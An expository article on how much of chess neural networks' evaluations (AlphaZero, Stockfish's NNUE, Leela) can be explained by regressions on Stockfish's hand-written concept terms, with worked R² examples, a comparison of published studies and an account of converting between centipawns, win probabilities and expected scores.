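# Scale, correlated terms and position choice in measuring how much of a chess evaluation human concepts explain

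## What it means to explain a share of a chess evaluation

In computer chess, an evaluation is a number that a program assigns to a position to show which side stands better and by how much. For decades, programmers wrote the rules for this number by hand. Claude Shannon sketched the method in 1950. Nobody had an exact formula for judging a position, and probably nobody ever would, but a program could approximate one from the pieces on the board, pawn formation, mobility and similar features. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, a set of university course notes, quotes Shannon's caution that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity".

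The strongest engines (programs that play chess) now compute the evaluation with neural networks, which contain no written rules about pawns or kings, so the evaluation is hard to interpret. One remedy is to go back to the hand-written concepts, fit them to the network's output, and report how much of its variation the fit reproduces. A sentence like "human concepts explain 60 percent of the evaluation" (an invented figure) reports a fit of this kind. The percentage measures how closely the fitted values follow the network's evaluations over a particular sample of positions, not how much of the network's chess knowledge people already have.

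### A forecast and a sum

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has a network with two outputs. The policy head proposes moves, and the value head gives the position a single number, called the value estimate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the last operation in the value head as tanh, a function that maps any number to one between -1 and 1. A value near 1 means an almost certain win for the side to move, and a value near -1 means an almost certain loss.

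The value head learns from game results. AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing each move with a search of 800 simulations, and the result of each game becomes the target for positions sampled from it. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and actual results. In four fifths of the games, the engine resigned once its expected score fell to 5 percent, so the network's forecasts had some influence on the results it learned from. A value of 0.3 is therefore a forecast, which might stand for 50 percent wins, 30 percent draws and 20 percent losses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same training target for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

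A classical evaluation is instead the sum of scores from functions written by programmers, each of which scores one feature of the position. The best-known example was in Stockfish, a free engine that has long been among the strongest in the world. The total is traditionally measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means an advantage worth a pawn and a half. The sum has no ceiling near the values that occur in play. An extra queen adds about nine pawns by the textbook count whether the game is level or already won, while a value estimate of 0.97 has almost no room left to rise.

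Stockfish later also added a small neural network, NNUE. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained it on millions of positions, using evaluations from moderate-depth searches. Its training targets were these engine scores, whereas AlphaZero's were game results.

### The concept terms

A concept term is a human-written function that scores one feature of a position. McGrath and colleagues allow any function from a position to a number, and their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Most terms in this line of work come from Stockfish's classical evaluation, because a computer can apply them to millions of positions without a human judge.

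*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists thirteen terms for Stockfish 14.1, and the table gives a chess example for each. The numbers come from a 2022 copy of Stockfish's source code, which stores every bonus as a pair of scores, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. They are in the engine's internal units, which Stockfish divides by its endgame value for a pawn when it prints a score.

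| Term | Chess example | Middlegame / endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | White has an extra knight; the knight's square also affects its value | varies |
| Imbalance | White has two bishops against a bishop and a knight | varies |
| Pawns | Two white pawns stand on the c-file with no neighbours on the b- or d-file | penalty, varies |
| Knights | A pawn protects a white knight on d5 and no black pawn can ever attack it | +54 / +34 |
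| Bishops | A bishop on a long diagonal bears on two central squares | +45 / 0 |
| Rooks | A rook stands on a file without pawns | +49 / +26 |
| Queens | A black rook faces White's queen with one piece in between | -57 / -19 |
| Mobility | A knight attacks eight useful squares | +37 / +26 |
| | A knight attacks none | -62 / -79 |
| King safety | Black's queen and rook bear on the squares around White's king | penalty, varies |
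| Threats | A safe white pawn attacks a black rook | +167 / +99 |
| Passed pawns | No black pawn can stop a white pawn on the seventh rank (basic bonus) | +284 / +269 |
| Space | White has many safe squares behind its central pawns | varies / 0 |
| Winnable | Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours, so an extra pawn may not win | shrinks the endgame score |

For most terms the program computes a score for White, computes the same score for Black, and subtracts. It then blends the two columns according to how much material remains. The phase number P runs from 128 in a full middlegame down to 0 in a bare endgame, the range given in Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*. With M for the middlegame total, E for the endgame total and s for a factor that shrinks E when the position is hard to win, the evaluation is

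evaluation = [M × P + E × s × (128 − P)] / 128.

With s at 1, the rook on its open file is worth 49 at the start of the middlegame, 37.5 halfway through and 26 at the end. McGrath and colleagues use these blended scores as their concept values, and so do Pálsson and Björnsson.

Some of the functions are much more complex than counts. King safety in the 2022 code adds up danger points, such as 1,071 if an enemy rook can safely give check and 183 for each weak square near the king, and subtracts 873 if the enemy has no queen. It then squares the total and divides by 4,096 to get the main part of the middlegame penalty, so doubling the danger from 1,000 to 2,000 raises this part of the penalty from 244 units to 976. The danger total also includes the difference in mobility between the two sides, so king safety and mobility overlap by construction. A model that is linear in these terms is therefore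 still quite nonlinear in the features used to compute them.

### Labels from a retired program

Current versions of Stockfish no longer contain this evaluation, which the developers deleted in July 2023. In their note on the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, they write that they had kept the code frozen through five releases in the hope that it would help the network or the search, but it had not. The code made up roughly a quarter of the program. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered playing strength by a negligible 1.7 to 2.4 points on the Elo rating scale. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without it. Newer source code still has a plain material count beside the network.

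So researchers who want these labels have to take them from old versions of Stockfish. Sandmann and colleagues use the terms of Stockfish 8, from 2016, to keep their results comparable with a 2019 book on AlphaZero's games. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) describes positions with ten Stockfish terms but doesn't name the version, which is very unlikely to be a current one.

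A frozen set of labels allows a study from 2021 and one from 2026 to use the same measure. But there are several versions of the Stockfish concepts, and percentages that rest on different versions are not strictly comparable. The main Stockfish 8 concepts that McGrath and colleagues list do not include a "winnable" term, while Stockfish 14.1 has one. Narayanan and colleagues have one term for all the pieces, where the other lists have four, and a separate term for the bishop pair.

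### Surrogate regression, step by step

A surrogate regression is a simple model that predicts a network's value estimate from concept terms. For this regression, Pálsson and Björnsson treat the network as a black box and use only its output.

1. Choose a position set, for example positions from a database of human games. Remove duplicates, because opening positions recur in thousands of games and could otherwise end up in both the fitting and the test data.
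2. Compute every concept term for every position. Here the old code has some quirks. The 2022 version of Stockfish gives no evaluation when a king is in check, so those positions drop out. When one side is far ahead it stops early, and the terms it skipped appear as zeros.
3. Run the network once on each position, without any search, and record the value estimate. The signs have to match: a value from the point of view of the side to move needs terms from the same point of view.
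4. Fit the weights. The prediction is v̂ = g(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ), where each c is a concept term, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and g is a link function such as tanh, or nothing at all in a plain linear model. The computer looks for the weights that make the prediction errors as small as possible by some measure, often the sum of their squares.
5. Score the fitted model on held-out positions, which played no part in the fitting. McGrath and colleagues fitted on 100,000 positions and tested on another 30,000.

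If the target is the classical evaluation itself, every weight should come out at 1 and the fit should be almost perfect, because that evaluation is the sum of its terms, apart from rounding and a few special endgames. A network's evaluation need not be a sum of those terms, and these studies measure how far the fit falls short of perfect.

### R² on five positions

The usual score is R², the share of the variance of the value estimate that the surrogate regression reproduces:

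R² = 1 − Σ(vᵢ − v̂ᵢ)² / Σ(vᵢ − v̄)².

Here vᵢ is the network's value for position i, v̂ᵢ is the prediction, and v̄ is the average of the network's values over the test positions. The difference vᵢ − v̂ᵢ is the residual. If the predictions are perfect, R² is 1. A model that predicts v̄ for every position scores 0, and a bad model can score below 0 on held-out positions.

Suppose a fit on other positions gives material a weight of 0.2 and mobility a weight of 0.1. Both terms are in pawns, and the fit has no constant and no link function. The results for five invented test positions follow.

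| Position | Material | Mobility | Network's value | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | -1 | 0 | -0.3 | -0.2 | -0.1 |
| D | +3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| E | -2 | +1 | 0.1 | -0.3 | 0.4 |

Four of the squared residuals are 0.01 and the fifth is 0.16, so they add up to 0.20. The network's values average 0.2, and their squared distances from that average (0.01, 0.04, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01) add up to 0.56. R² is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.56, or about 0.64.

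Most of the unexplained 36 percent comes from position E, where the side to move is two pawns down but the network still rates that side slightly better, perhaps because it has an attack. The residual shows the disagreement but not its cause. Without position E, R² rises to 0.93, even though the network and weights are unchanged.

A term's weight depends on the unit the term is measured in. Material has twice the weight of mobility here, but if material were measured in centipawns, its weight would be 0.002 and the predictions would not change. Researchers therefore often compare terms by their standardised weights, which are the raw weights multiplied by each term's standard deviation in the position set. In the five positions the standard deviation is 1.72 for material and 0.49 for mobility, so the standardised weights are about 0.34 and 0.05. Material now looks seven times as important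 as mobility, instead of twice as important, but part of that gap reflects how much material happens to vary in this sample.

### Probing runs in the other direction

Papers on chess networks often report a second kind of regression, called a probe, which also has an R² and is easy to confuse with the first. A probe predicts a concept from the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. Each layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved stage of training. They scored the numerical concepts with the formula above, replacing the value estimate with the concept.

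A high probe score means that a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer. It doesn't show that the network's value depends on that information. For example, each player's piece counts are trivial to predict from every layer at every stage of training, and from the raw input, because the input lists the pieces. Being able to predict them from an untrained network therefore doesn't show how its value head treats a missing rook. A surrogate regression predicts the output directly from the concepts, without using the network's internal layers. Its R² can be low even when probes find every concept in the network, for instance because the network combines the concepts in ways that a weighted sum cannot match.

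### Three choices behind the percentage

The 0.64 in the example depends on decisions the researcher makes before calculating it. One is the scale of the evaluation. Centipawns spread positions that are already won over a very wide range, while a forecast between -1 and 1 compresses them, so the same disagreement between network and concepts can count for a lot or very little. Another is which positions to include. Dropping a single position raised R² from 0.64 to 0.93, and real samples differ by much more than one position. To say how much of the 0.64 belongs to material and how much to mobility, the researcher also has to choose a credit rule. R² is a property of the whole model, and a side with an extra rook usually has more squares to move to as well, so the rule has to divide the part that the two terms share.

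## Two published fits and the choices behind them

Two groups have published regressions that predict a strong network's evaluation from Stockfish's terms, for different reasons. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know when in training AlphaZero's value estimate begins to follow human concepts. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson compared Stockfish's NNUE with the hand-written evaluation that the same program still contained. Both groups reported weights, but only Pálsson and Björnsson reported the share of variance explained.

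### AlphaZero's value from piece counts

McGrath and colleagues published a preprint in 2021 and a revised version in the journal PNAS in 2022. All their value fits use tanh as the link function, to match the last step of AlphaZero's value head. They chose the weights that minimize the average absolute error, |v − v̂|, instead of the more common squared error, because they had found that squared error made the piece weights systematically too low.

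The positions came from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. The researchers drew 100,000 games at random, took every position from them, removed duplicates, and sampled 100,000 positions for fitting. They repeated the fit on snapshots of the network from a training run of one million steps, each an update on a batch of 4,096 positions. They also trained the network three times from different random starting points to see whether the weights came out the same.

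One set of fits used only piece counts. Its five terms are the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and it used only positions where at least one of these terms was nonzero. This restriction makes sense for finding piece values, because when all five terms are zero, the prediction is tanh(b) whatever the weights are, so the position gives no information about them. Including such positions would have changed the weights very little, but it would probably have lowered R², because the model has to give all of them the same value.

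The researchers divided each weight by the pawn's weight to get piece values. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for a pawn, 0.6 for a knight and 1.8 for a queen (invented numbers), with b at zero. The knight is then worth 3 pawns and the queen 9. Winning a knight raises the predicted value from 0 to tanh(0.6), or 0.54, if material was level, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if the side was already a queen up. The knight's weight is the same in both cases, but it adds less in the second because the tanh curve flattens.

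McGrath and colleagues plot piece values over training time and found that they settled close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 steps. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier set that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero and piece counts in 2020: 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. The conventional values are 3, 3, 5 and 9. It is striking that a network that learned only from its own games ended up with roughly the values people use. But these values are ratios between pieces, and they would look the same whether piece counts explained most of the evaluation or only a small part of it.

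### When six Stockfish terms gain weight

The other set of fits used standardised weights for six terms from Stockfish 8: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. It left out several others, including passed pawns. If AlphaZero's value depends on passed pawns, that dependence must appear in the residual or in the weights of terms that correlate with them.

Before training, none of the six weights differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but stayed small until about 32,000. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network learns what pieces are worth before it learns the subtler concepts.

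Games between the snapshots support this order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied them before he saw the other results. He thought the network at 16,000 steps judged material crudely and lost games because of it, and that this weakness was gone by 32,000 steps. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, especially in unbalanced positions where one side gives up material for an attack.

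The growth of a weight is still harder to interpret than the order in which the weights appear. Every snapshot uses the same positions, so the spread of the six terms is fixed, but the spread of the network's values can change during training. If an early network gives nearly every position a value close to zero, all six weights must be small, and they will all grow once its values spread out. Part of the rise after 32,000 steps could therefore come from this wider spread, without any change in the relative importance of the concepts.

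Imbalance, the term that rewards combinations such as the bishop pair, behaves differently from the other five terms. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report a small negative weight for it. In the journal version, they report a minimal weight that appears at 32,000 steps and soon returns to approximately zero. A small negative weight means that the predicted value falls slightly when the imbalance score rises and the other five terms stay the same. But the sign of a tiny weight is unreliable when terms overlap, and imbalance and material overlap because both depend on which pieces are on the board. The negative weight is therefore not evidence that the network penalizes the bishop pair.

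Some separate evidence suggests that imbalance has little effect on the value head. Probes could recover the imbalance score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the two heads. The value head takes that last layer as its input, so it probably doesn't directly use the score as Stockfish computes it.

### An R² that belongs to another regression

The preprint and the journal article both give weights for the six terms fitted to AlphaZero's value, and the journal article adds 95 percent confidence intervals. Neither the preprint's section on these fits nor the journal article's main text gives an R², which would show how much of the value the terms explain. Omitting it is reasonable in a study of when concepts emerge, but a confidence interval doesn't measure fit. With 100,000 positions, a term whose correlation with the value is only 0.1 would have a weight about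 thirty standard errors from zero in a simple regression, yet it would explain 1 percent of the variance.

The preprint reports an R² above 0.75 for a probe that predicts Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations. The probe therefore explains more than 75 percent of the variance in Stockfish's score, which is different from the share of AlphaZero's evaluation that Stockfish's concepts explain.

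The two regressions are easy to confuse because both are in the same paper, use the same archive and the same number of positions, and relate Stockfish's evaluation to AlphaZero's network. The two directions can give very different R² values because a probe draws on thousands of activations. If each regression had a single predictor, R² would be the squared correlation between the two quantities, which is the same in both directions.

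A small example shows how different. Let s be Stockfish's score and let k be some knowledge that Stockfish lacks. Assume that s and k are uncorrelated and that each has a variance of 1. Suppose that one layer of a network contains both of them, and that the network's value (ignoring the tanh) is

v = 0.6s + 0.8k.

A probe can read Stockfish's score, s, directly from the layer, so its R² is 1. The variance of the network's evaluation, v, is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and a regression of v on s explains only the 0.36.

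AlphaZero has a further gap between the two. McGrath and colleagues found that the probe for the total score was most accurate at the tenth of the network's twenty layers, halfway to the layer that feeds the value head. They also found that Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers after 100,000 training steps.

### Stockfish's network against its old evaluation

Unlike the AlphaZero team, Pálsson and Björnsson had an engine, Stockfish 14.1, that could evaluate any position with either NNUE or the classical sum of terms, so they could run the same regressions on both evaluations of each position. They took 100,000 random positions from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated and that the developers of Stockfish's networks recommended for training. They fitted a linear model by least squares, with no link function, reasoning that the classical evaluation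 is itself a sum.

The piece-value fit for NNUE and the classical evaluation uses the same five count differences as AlphaZero's. Both sets of values were close to the textbook ones, with the classical evaluation's slightly higher, especially for the queen, and NNUE's slightly lower. The researchers also tried absolute error, which gave somewhat higher piece values than squared error, as it had for AlphaZero, but the contrast between NNUE and the classical evaluation remained.

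In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) infers from the lower values that NNUE puts less weight on the pieces and more on other things, such as their position and activity. The values don't quite support this, because they are ratios to the weight of a pawn. A queen's value is lower if the network gives queens less weight, but also if it gives pawns more. If all five weights were half as large, NNUE would depend less on material, but the ratios would not change.

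The other fit predicts NNUE's evaluation from the classical terms. It explains less than 50 percent of the variance, which Pálsson and Björnsson call "a relatively low fidelity" and take as a sign of considerable disagreement between the two evaluations. In his thesis, Pálsson gives the same result as approximately 50 percent and uses it to support the claim that the network contains a substantial amount of knowledge that people can explain. Both descriptions are fair, which is a good reason to look at how the number was produced before reading too much into it.

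The figure of "less than 50 percent" for NNUE is also hard to reconcile with the conference paper's table dividing R² among the terms. The table's entries should add up to the R² of the whole fit. They add up to 1.000 for the classical evaluation, as they should, but to 0.749 for NNUE.

The weights in this study can be compared with 1, the weight of every term in the classical evaluation. If king safety had a weight of 0.5 in the regression for NNUE (an invented figure), a king-safety score worth one pawn in the classical evaluation would correspond to half a pawn in NNUE's. The largest disagreements were in winnable, space and king safety, which all had lower weights for NNUE.

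The network can account for king safety even if Stockfish's king-safety term has a low weight. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at individual positions and found that NNUE assessed attacks on the king better than the classical evaluation did. They conclude that the network has another, more effective way of assessing king safety that the old formula doesn't capture. The regression tests a particular formula for each concept, so a concept that matters a great deal can still get a low weight if its formula is poor.

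The design of NNUE could also account for part of the shortfall. After its first layer, the network splits into eight small sub-networks, and the number of pieces on the board determines which one computes the evaluation. One sub-network covers positions with 29 to 32 pieces, the next covers 25 to 28, and so on. The surrogate regression fits all eight with one set of weights. If a term matters much more in one sub-network than in another, the regression gives it roughly an average weight, and the difference ends up in the residual. A separate regression for each sub-network might therefore reach a higher R² with the same human concepts.

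Pálsson and Björnsson also ran a regression on simpler features. It kept the piece counts and added yes-or-no features such as the bishop pair, doubled pawns and connected rooks, but left out Stockfish's material and imbalance terms, which would have measured the same things. Other things being equal, NNUE's evaluation was higher for a side that had the bishop pair, connected rooks or control of an open file, or whose opponent had doubled pawns.

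This weight and the near-zero weight of imbalance in AlphaZero measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that the two networks value the bishop pair differently. Stockfish's imbalance term scores many combinations of pieces besides the bishop pair, and AlphaZero's fit included it alongside Stockfish's own material term instead of plain piece counts.

### Why the results can't be ranked

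The same difficulty applies to the studies as a whole, as the table shows.

| | McGrath and colleagues | Pálsson and Björnsson |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlphaZero, at many stages of training | NNUE in Stockfish 14.1, fully trained |
| Target and unit | Value estimate, between -1 and 1 | Evaluation without search, on Stockfish's pawn-based scale |
| Link function | tanh | None |
| Loss | Absolute error | Squared error |
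| Terms | Piece-count differences; six Stockfish 8 terms in standard deviations | Piece-count differences; Stockfish 14.1's classical terms; simple features |
| Positions | 100,000 from human games; unequal piece counts only in the piece fit | 100,000 from a Leela Chess Zero dataset |
| Statistic reported | Weights with confidence intervals | Weights, and an R² below 50 percent |

The designs have almost nothing in common apart from the piece-count terms and the sample size. If DeepMind published the missing R² and it was 0.70, the gap of 0.20 or more would not by itself show that AlphaZero thinks more like a human than Stockfish does. The gap could come from the tanh, from the different versions of the Stockfish terms, or from the human games, which may contain more positions with a simple material advantage. The loss function also matters, because the weights that minimise absolute error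 are generally not the ones that give the highest R².

Some of these differences would work against each other. Adding terms to a least-squares fit can't lower its R² on the positions used for fitting, so the Stockfish study's longer list of terms should raise NNUE's figure. Nobody knows how large these effects are for these two networks, so there is no way to subtract them before comparing the figures.

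Both studies found piece values near the textbook ones, despite using different networks, scales, losses and positions. This agreement is more informative than a difference would be, because so many different choices seem unlikely to have produced the same result by accident.

A fair comparison would change one row of the table at a time, for example by fitting both networks on the same positions with the same terms, link and loss. Only DeepMind can do this with AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues write that sharing the code, the network weights or the data generated from them would be technically infeasible at present. Stockfish is open source, and Pálsson has published the code for his experiments.

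### Later work on Leela and Stockfish

Leela Chess Zero is the obvious substitute for AlphaZero. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) used a family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture, including snapshots from training. They repeated the concept probes for eight yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a side can give checkmate or capture the enemy queen, plus a control with random labels. They found results very similar to those for AlphaZero but did not repeat the value regression.

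Sandmann and colleagues also work with Leela and with Stockfish 8's terms, but they study moves. For each layer of the network, they measure how much the moves that layer would choose are expected to change each concept score. There seems to be no published regression of Leela's value estimate on Stockfish's terms, although the networks are public and the method is simple. Such a regression would be the quickest way to estimate how much of an AlphaZero-like network's evaluation those terms explain.

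Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) explains Stockfish's evaluations through individual pieces rather than concepts. Spinnato removed pieces from a position in many combinations, had Stockfish 17.1 evaluate each result, and converted the scores to White's chance of winning. He then used these to calculate each piece's contribution. In a position with two white rooks against a black queen, each rook contributes +0.28 and the queen -0.56, so the contributions cancel and the total stays at the starting value of 0.5.

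The contributions add up to the engine's evaluation by construction, so there is no residual and no R² to report. But they hold for one position only. In another of his examples, White's active rook contributes 0.56 towards White's chances and Black's hemmed-in rook only 0.32 towards Black's. A surrogate regression would have to give both rooks the same weight and account for the difference with other terms, such as mobility.

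Tang and colleagues measured how inaccurate fixed piece values are. They defined a piece's value in a position as Stockfish 17's evaluation with the piece minus its evaluation without it. They computed about 12 million of these values from grandmaster games played in 2023 and trained models to predict them. A model given only the piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 78 centipawns on average, and a model also given the rest of the board was wrong by 65. In one pair of positions, the simpler models valued a black bishop on g7 at 539 centipawns both times. The fuller model valued it at 453 where White's pawns blocked its diagonal and 950 where it was part of an attack.

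Those evaluations come from a search to depth 20, and the errors are in centipawns, so they can't be used to update the figure of less than 50 percent for NNUE. The errors do suggest that much of a piece's value depends on the pieces around it. A regression on piece counts can't capture this, and a regression on concept terms captures it only where someone wrote a term for it.

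## Converting between centipawns, win probability and expected score

Tang and colleagues report errors in centipawns from Stockfish 17, while Pálsson and Björnsson use evaluations from Stockfish 14.1. The two versions use different units, because Stockfish's developers redefined the centipawn in November 2022. Leela Chess Zero's developers have changed their conversion at least three times, and the chess site Lichess uses its own curve to turn Stockfish's centipawns into percentages. To interpret a score of +1.00, a reader has to know which program, and often which version, produced it.

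### From the value of a pawn to the chance of winning

Before the change, Stockfish divided its internal scores by its endgame pawn value, 208, so an internal score of 416 appeared as +2.00. This suited the classical evaluation, which used the same constant to count pawns.

With NNUE the constant lost its meaning, because the network's scores come from training and don't use a fixed pawn value. *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (VandeVondele, 2022), the note that accompanied the change, lists the score at which Stockfish had a 50 percent chance of beating itself. That score rose by almost half in two years, from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 115 in June 2021, 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022.

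The developers responded by tying the evaluation to a fixed winning chance instead. Since version 15.1, according to Stockfish's release note, +1.00 has meant a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. This figure holds for games on Fishtest, the system the developers use to test changes to the engine, with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* adds that a later fit used only single-threaded games between versions of nearly equal strength. A position evaluated at +1.00 would win at a different rate against a weaker opponent or with a different amount of time.

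### Stockfish's win-draw-loss model

The link between score and result is a formula with two parameters. If v is the internal value, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw are

W = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v)/b)), L = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v)/b)), D = 1 − W − L.

Here a is the internal value at which Stockfish wins half its games, and b sets how gradually the winning chance rises around that point. Stockfish prints an internal value v as 100·v/a centipawns, so v = a appears as +1.00.

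At first a and b depended on the move number. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) gives the reason: a side with a score of +1 is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in the late endgame. When the developers redefined the centipawn, they set +1 to mean a 50 percent chance of winning at move 32, and the model still used the move number in Stockfish 16.1. Newer versions use the material on the board instead. Stockfish's 2025 source code adds up the conventional values of both sides' pieces. A full board has 78 points, and the model treats anything below 17 as 17. The reference point is 58, which is the total after, for example, an exchange of queens and one pair of pawns.

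This also changed the printed score. Versions 15.1 to 16.1 divided every internal value by one constant, so +1.00 meant a 50 percent chance of winning only around move 32. The newer code divides by the value of a for the material in the position, so +1.00 means 50 percent at any stage. With the coefficients of September 2026, a is 304 at the reference point, 283 on a full board and 344 with 17 points of material left. An internal value of 304 therefore appears as +1.00, +1.07 and +0.88 respectively.

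The developers refit the model from time to time. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, refit it to 109 million positions from about 2 million games played in August 2026. The constant fell from 385 to 304, so a position Stockfish previously showed as +0.78 now appears as roughly +1.00. The update changes the displayed numbers but not how the engine plays.

### Lichess's curve

Lichess uses Stockfish to analyse its users' games and converts the score, cp, with one fixed formula:

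Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × cp)) − 1).

At +1.00, cp is 100 and the exponential is 0.692. The fraction is then 2/1.692, or 1.182, and the result is 50 + 50 × 0.182, about 59 percent.

The constant comes from a fit to human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), written by the developer who made the fit, describes the data as Lichess games from June 2022 in which both players were rated at least 2300 and the time control was at least 8 minutes. Removing losses on time, abandoned games and very short games left 75,000 data points.

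Win% is an expected score despite its name, as *Exploring the python-chess module* points out. In a level position the formula gives each side 50 percent, which would leave no chance of a draw if these were win probabilities. The number makes sense as an expected score, which counts each draw as half a win.

### One score on two curves

The table applies Stockfish's September 2026 model, at 58 points of material, and Lichess's formula to the same printed scores. All figures are percentages.

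| Printed score | Stockfish: win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Lichess's Win% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7 | 98.7 | 0.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| +0.50 | 7.5 | 92.4 | 0.05 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| +1.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.004 | 75.0 | 59.1 |
| +1.50 | 92.5 | 7.5 | under 0.001 | 96.2 | 63.5 |
| +2.00 | 99.3 | 0.7 | under 0.001 | 99.7 | 67.6 |

At +1.00, Lichess's 59 percent is an expected score for human players, while Stockfish's 50 percent is a win probability. If the games Stockfish doesn't win are counted as draws, its expected score is 0.50 plus half of 0.50, or 75 percent. The engine therefore converts this advantage better than people do, by 16 points.

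Most of the gap comes from the difference between engine and human play. An engine that is a pawn up by this measure almost never loses, while a person who is a pawn up can still lose because both players keep making mistakes. Lichess's 59 percent could consist of 50 percent wins, 18 percent draws and 32 percent losses (an invented split, since the formula gives only the total). In that case humans would win as often as Stockfish, and the whole difference would come from games they lose where the engine would draw.

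Stronger players' results are closer to the engine's. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a blog post by jk_182, fits the same type of curve to classical games in which at least one player was rated above 2500 and the other was within 50 points. This curve is steeper and gives 68 percent at +1.00, but it overestimates the grandmasters' results from about +3 upwards. In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, players rated about 2000 scored about 2.5 percent even in hopeless positions. The slope of the curve depends on the players' rating, which the notes call a "nasty problem", so no single conversion from centipawns to expected score is right for players of all ratings.

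The change of unit also explains a little of the gap. Lichess's constant dates from before November 2022, but the site now applies the formula to scores from the latest Stockfish. By VandeVondele's figures, a score of +1.00 today would have been between +1.15 and +1.67 in the 2021 and 2022 versions. The formula converts those scores to 60 to 65 percent, still well short of 75 percent.

The curves also have different shapes. Lichess's is steepest at 0.00, where a small advantage already changes human results. Stockfish's is nearly flat there, because the engine draws almost all of those games, and steepest around +1.00. At +0.50 the expected score is slightly higher for humans, because Stockfish playing itself usually can't turn a half-pawn advantage into a win.

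### Why Leela separates wins, draws and losses

Leela's early networks, like AlphaZero's, predicted only an expected score, rescaled to run from -1 to 1. This number doesn't distinguish a quiet position from a wild one. Suppose one position has a 50 percent chance of a win and a 50 percent chance of a draw, and another has 60 percent wins, 30 percent draws and 10 percent losses. The expected score is 0.75 in both, and AlphaZero's value would be 0.5 in both, although the win probabilities differ by ten percentage points.

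The networks in Leela (Lc0) have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* illustrates the benefit with a drawn game between Leela and Stockfish in a computer championship. Stockfish's score was 0.0 from move 22 onward, while Leela's estimated draw probability was below one half until move 50, with real winning chances for both sides. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* compares two positions that Stockfish scores at about -0.5. A sharpness measure that rises with Leela's win and loss probabilities is 1.8 for one position and 0.14 for the other.

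Most chess interfaces still require scores in centipawns, so Leela has to convert its forecasts, and the formula has changed repeatedly. *Leela's pv score* (2018), a forum thread, quotes an early version, a logistic curve with a constant of 650. Chess for All Ages (2019) quotes its replacement, 290.68 × tan(3.096 × (p − 0.5)), where p is the expected score, and mentions that the developers had just changed that too. Ajedrecista, in *Long analysis of some opening positions*, gives another, 111.71 × tan(1.562 × (2p − 1)). An expected score of 0.75 converts to +7.14 pawns with the first formula, +2.84 with the second and +1.11 with the third.

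The current default is a score called WDL_mu. Lc0 (2023) introduced it with Stockfish's convention, so +1.00 means that White has a 50 percent chance of winning. By this measure, taking a centre pawn from White or an edge pawn from Black at the start of the game still costs about one pawn. For the exact definition, the announcement refers readers to the program's code. Stockfish's source code has a general formula with the same fixed point:

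score = (ln(1/L − 1) − ln(1/W − 1)) / (ln(1/L − 1) + ln(1/W − 1)).

If W is 0.5, the logarithm containing W is zero and the score is 1, whatever L is. If W equals L, the score is 0. With Stockfish's model for W and L, the expression reduces to v/a.

The two positions with an expected score of 0.75 now get different scores. With 50 percent wins and almost no losses the score is +1.00, and with 60 percent wins and 10 percent losses it is +1.45. Positions with different expected scores can also get the same score, since 50 percent wins, 30 percent draws and 20 percent losses also give +1.00 but an expected score of only 0.65. In Stockfish's model W and L both follow from v, so +1.00 always implies an expected score near 0.75. Leela predicts W and L separately, so its +1.00 implies no particular expected score.

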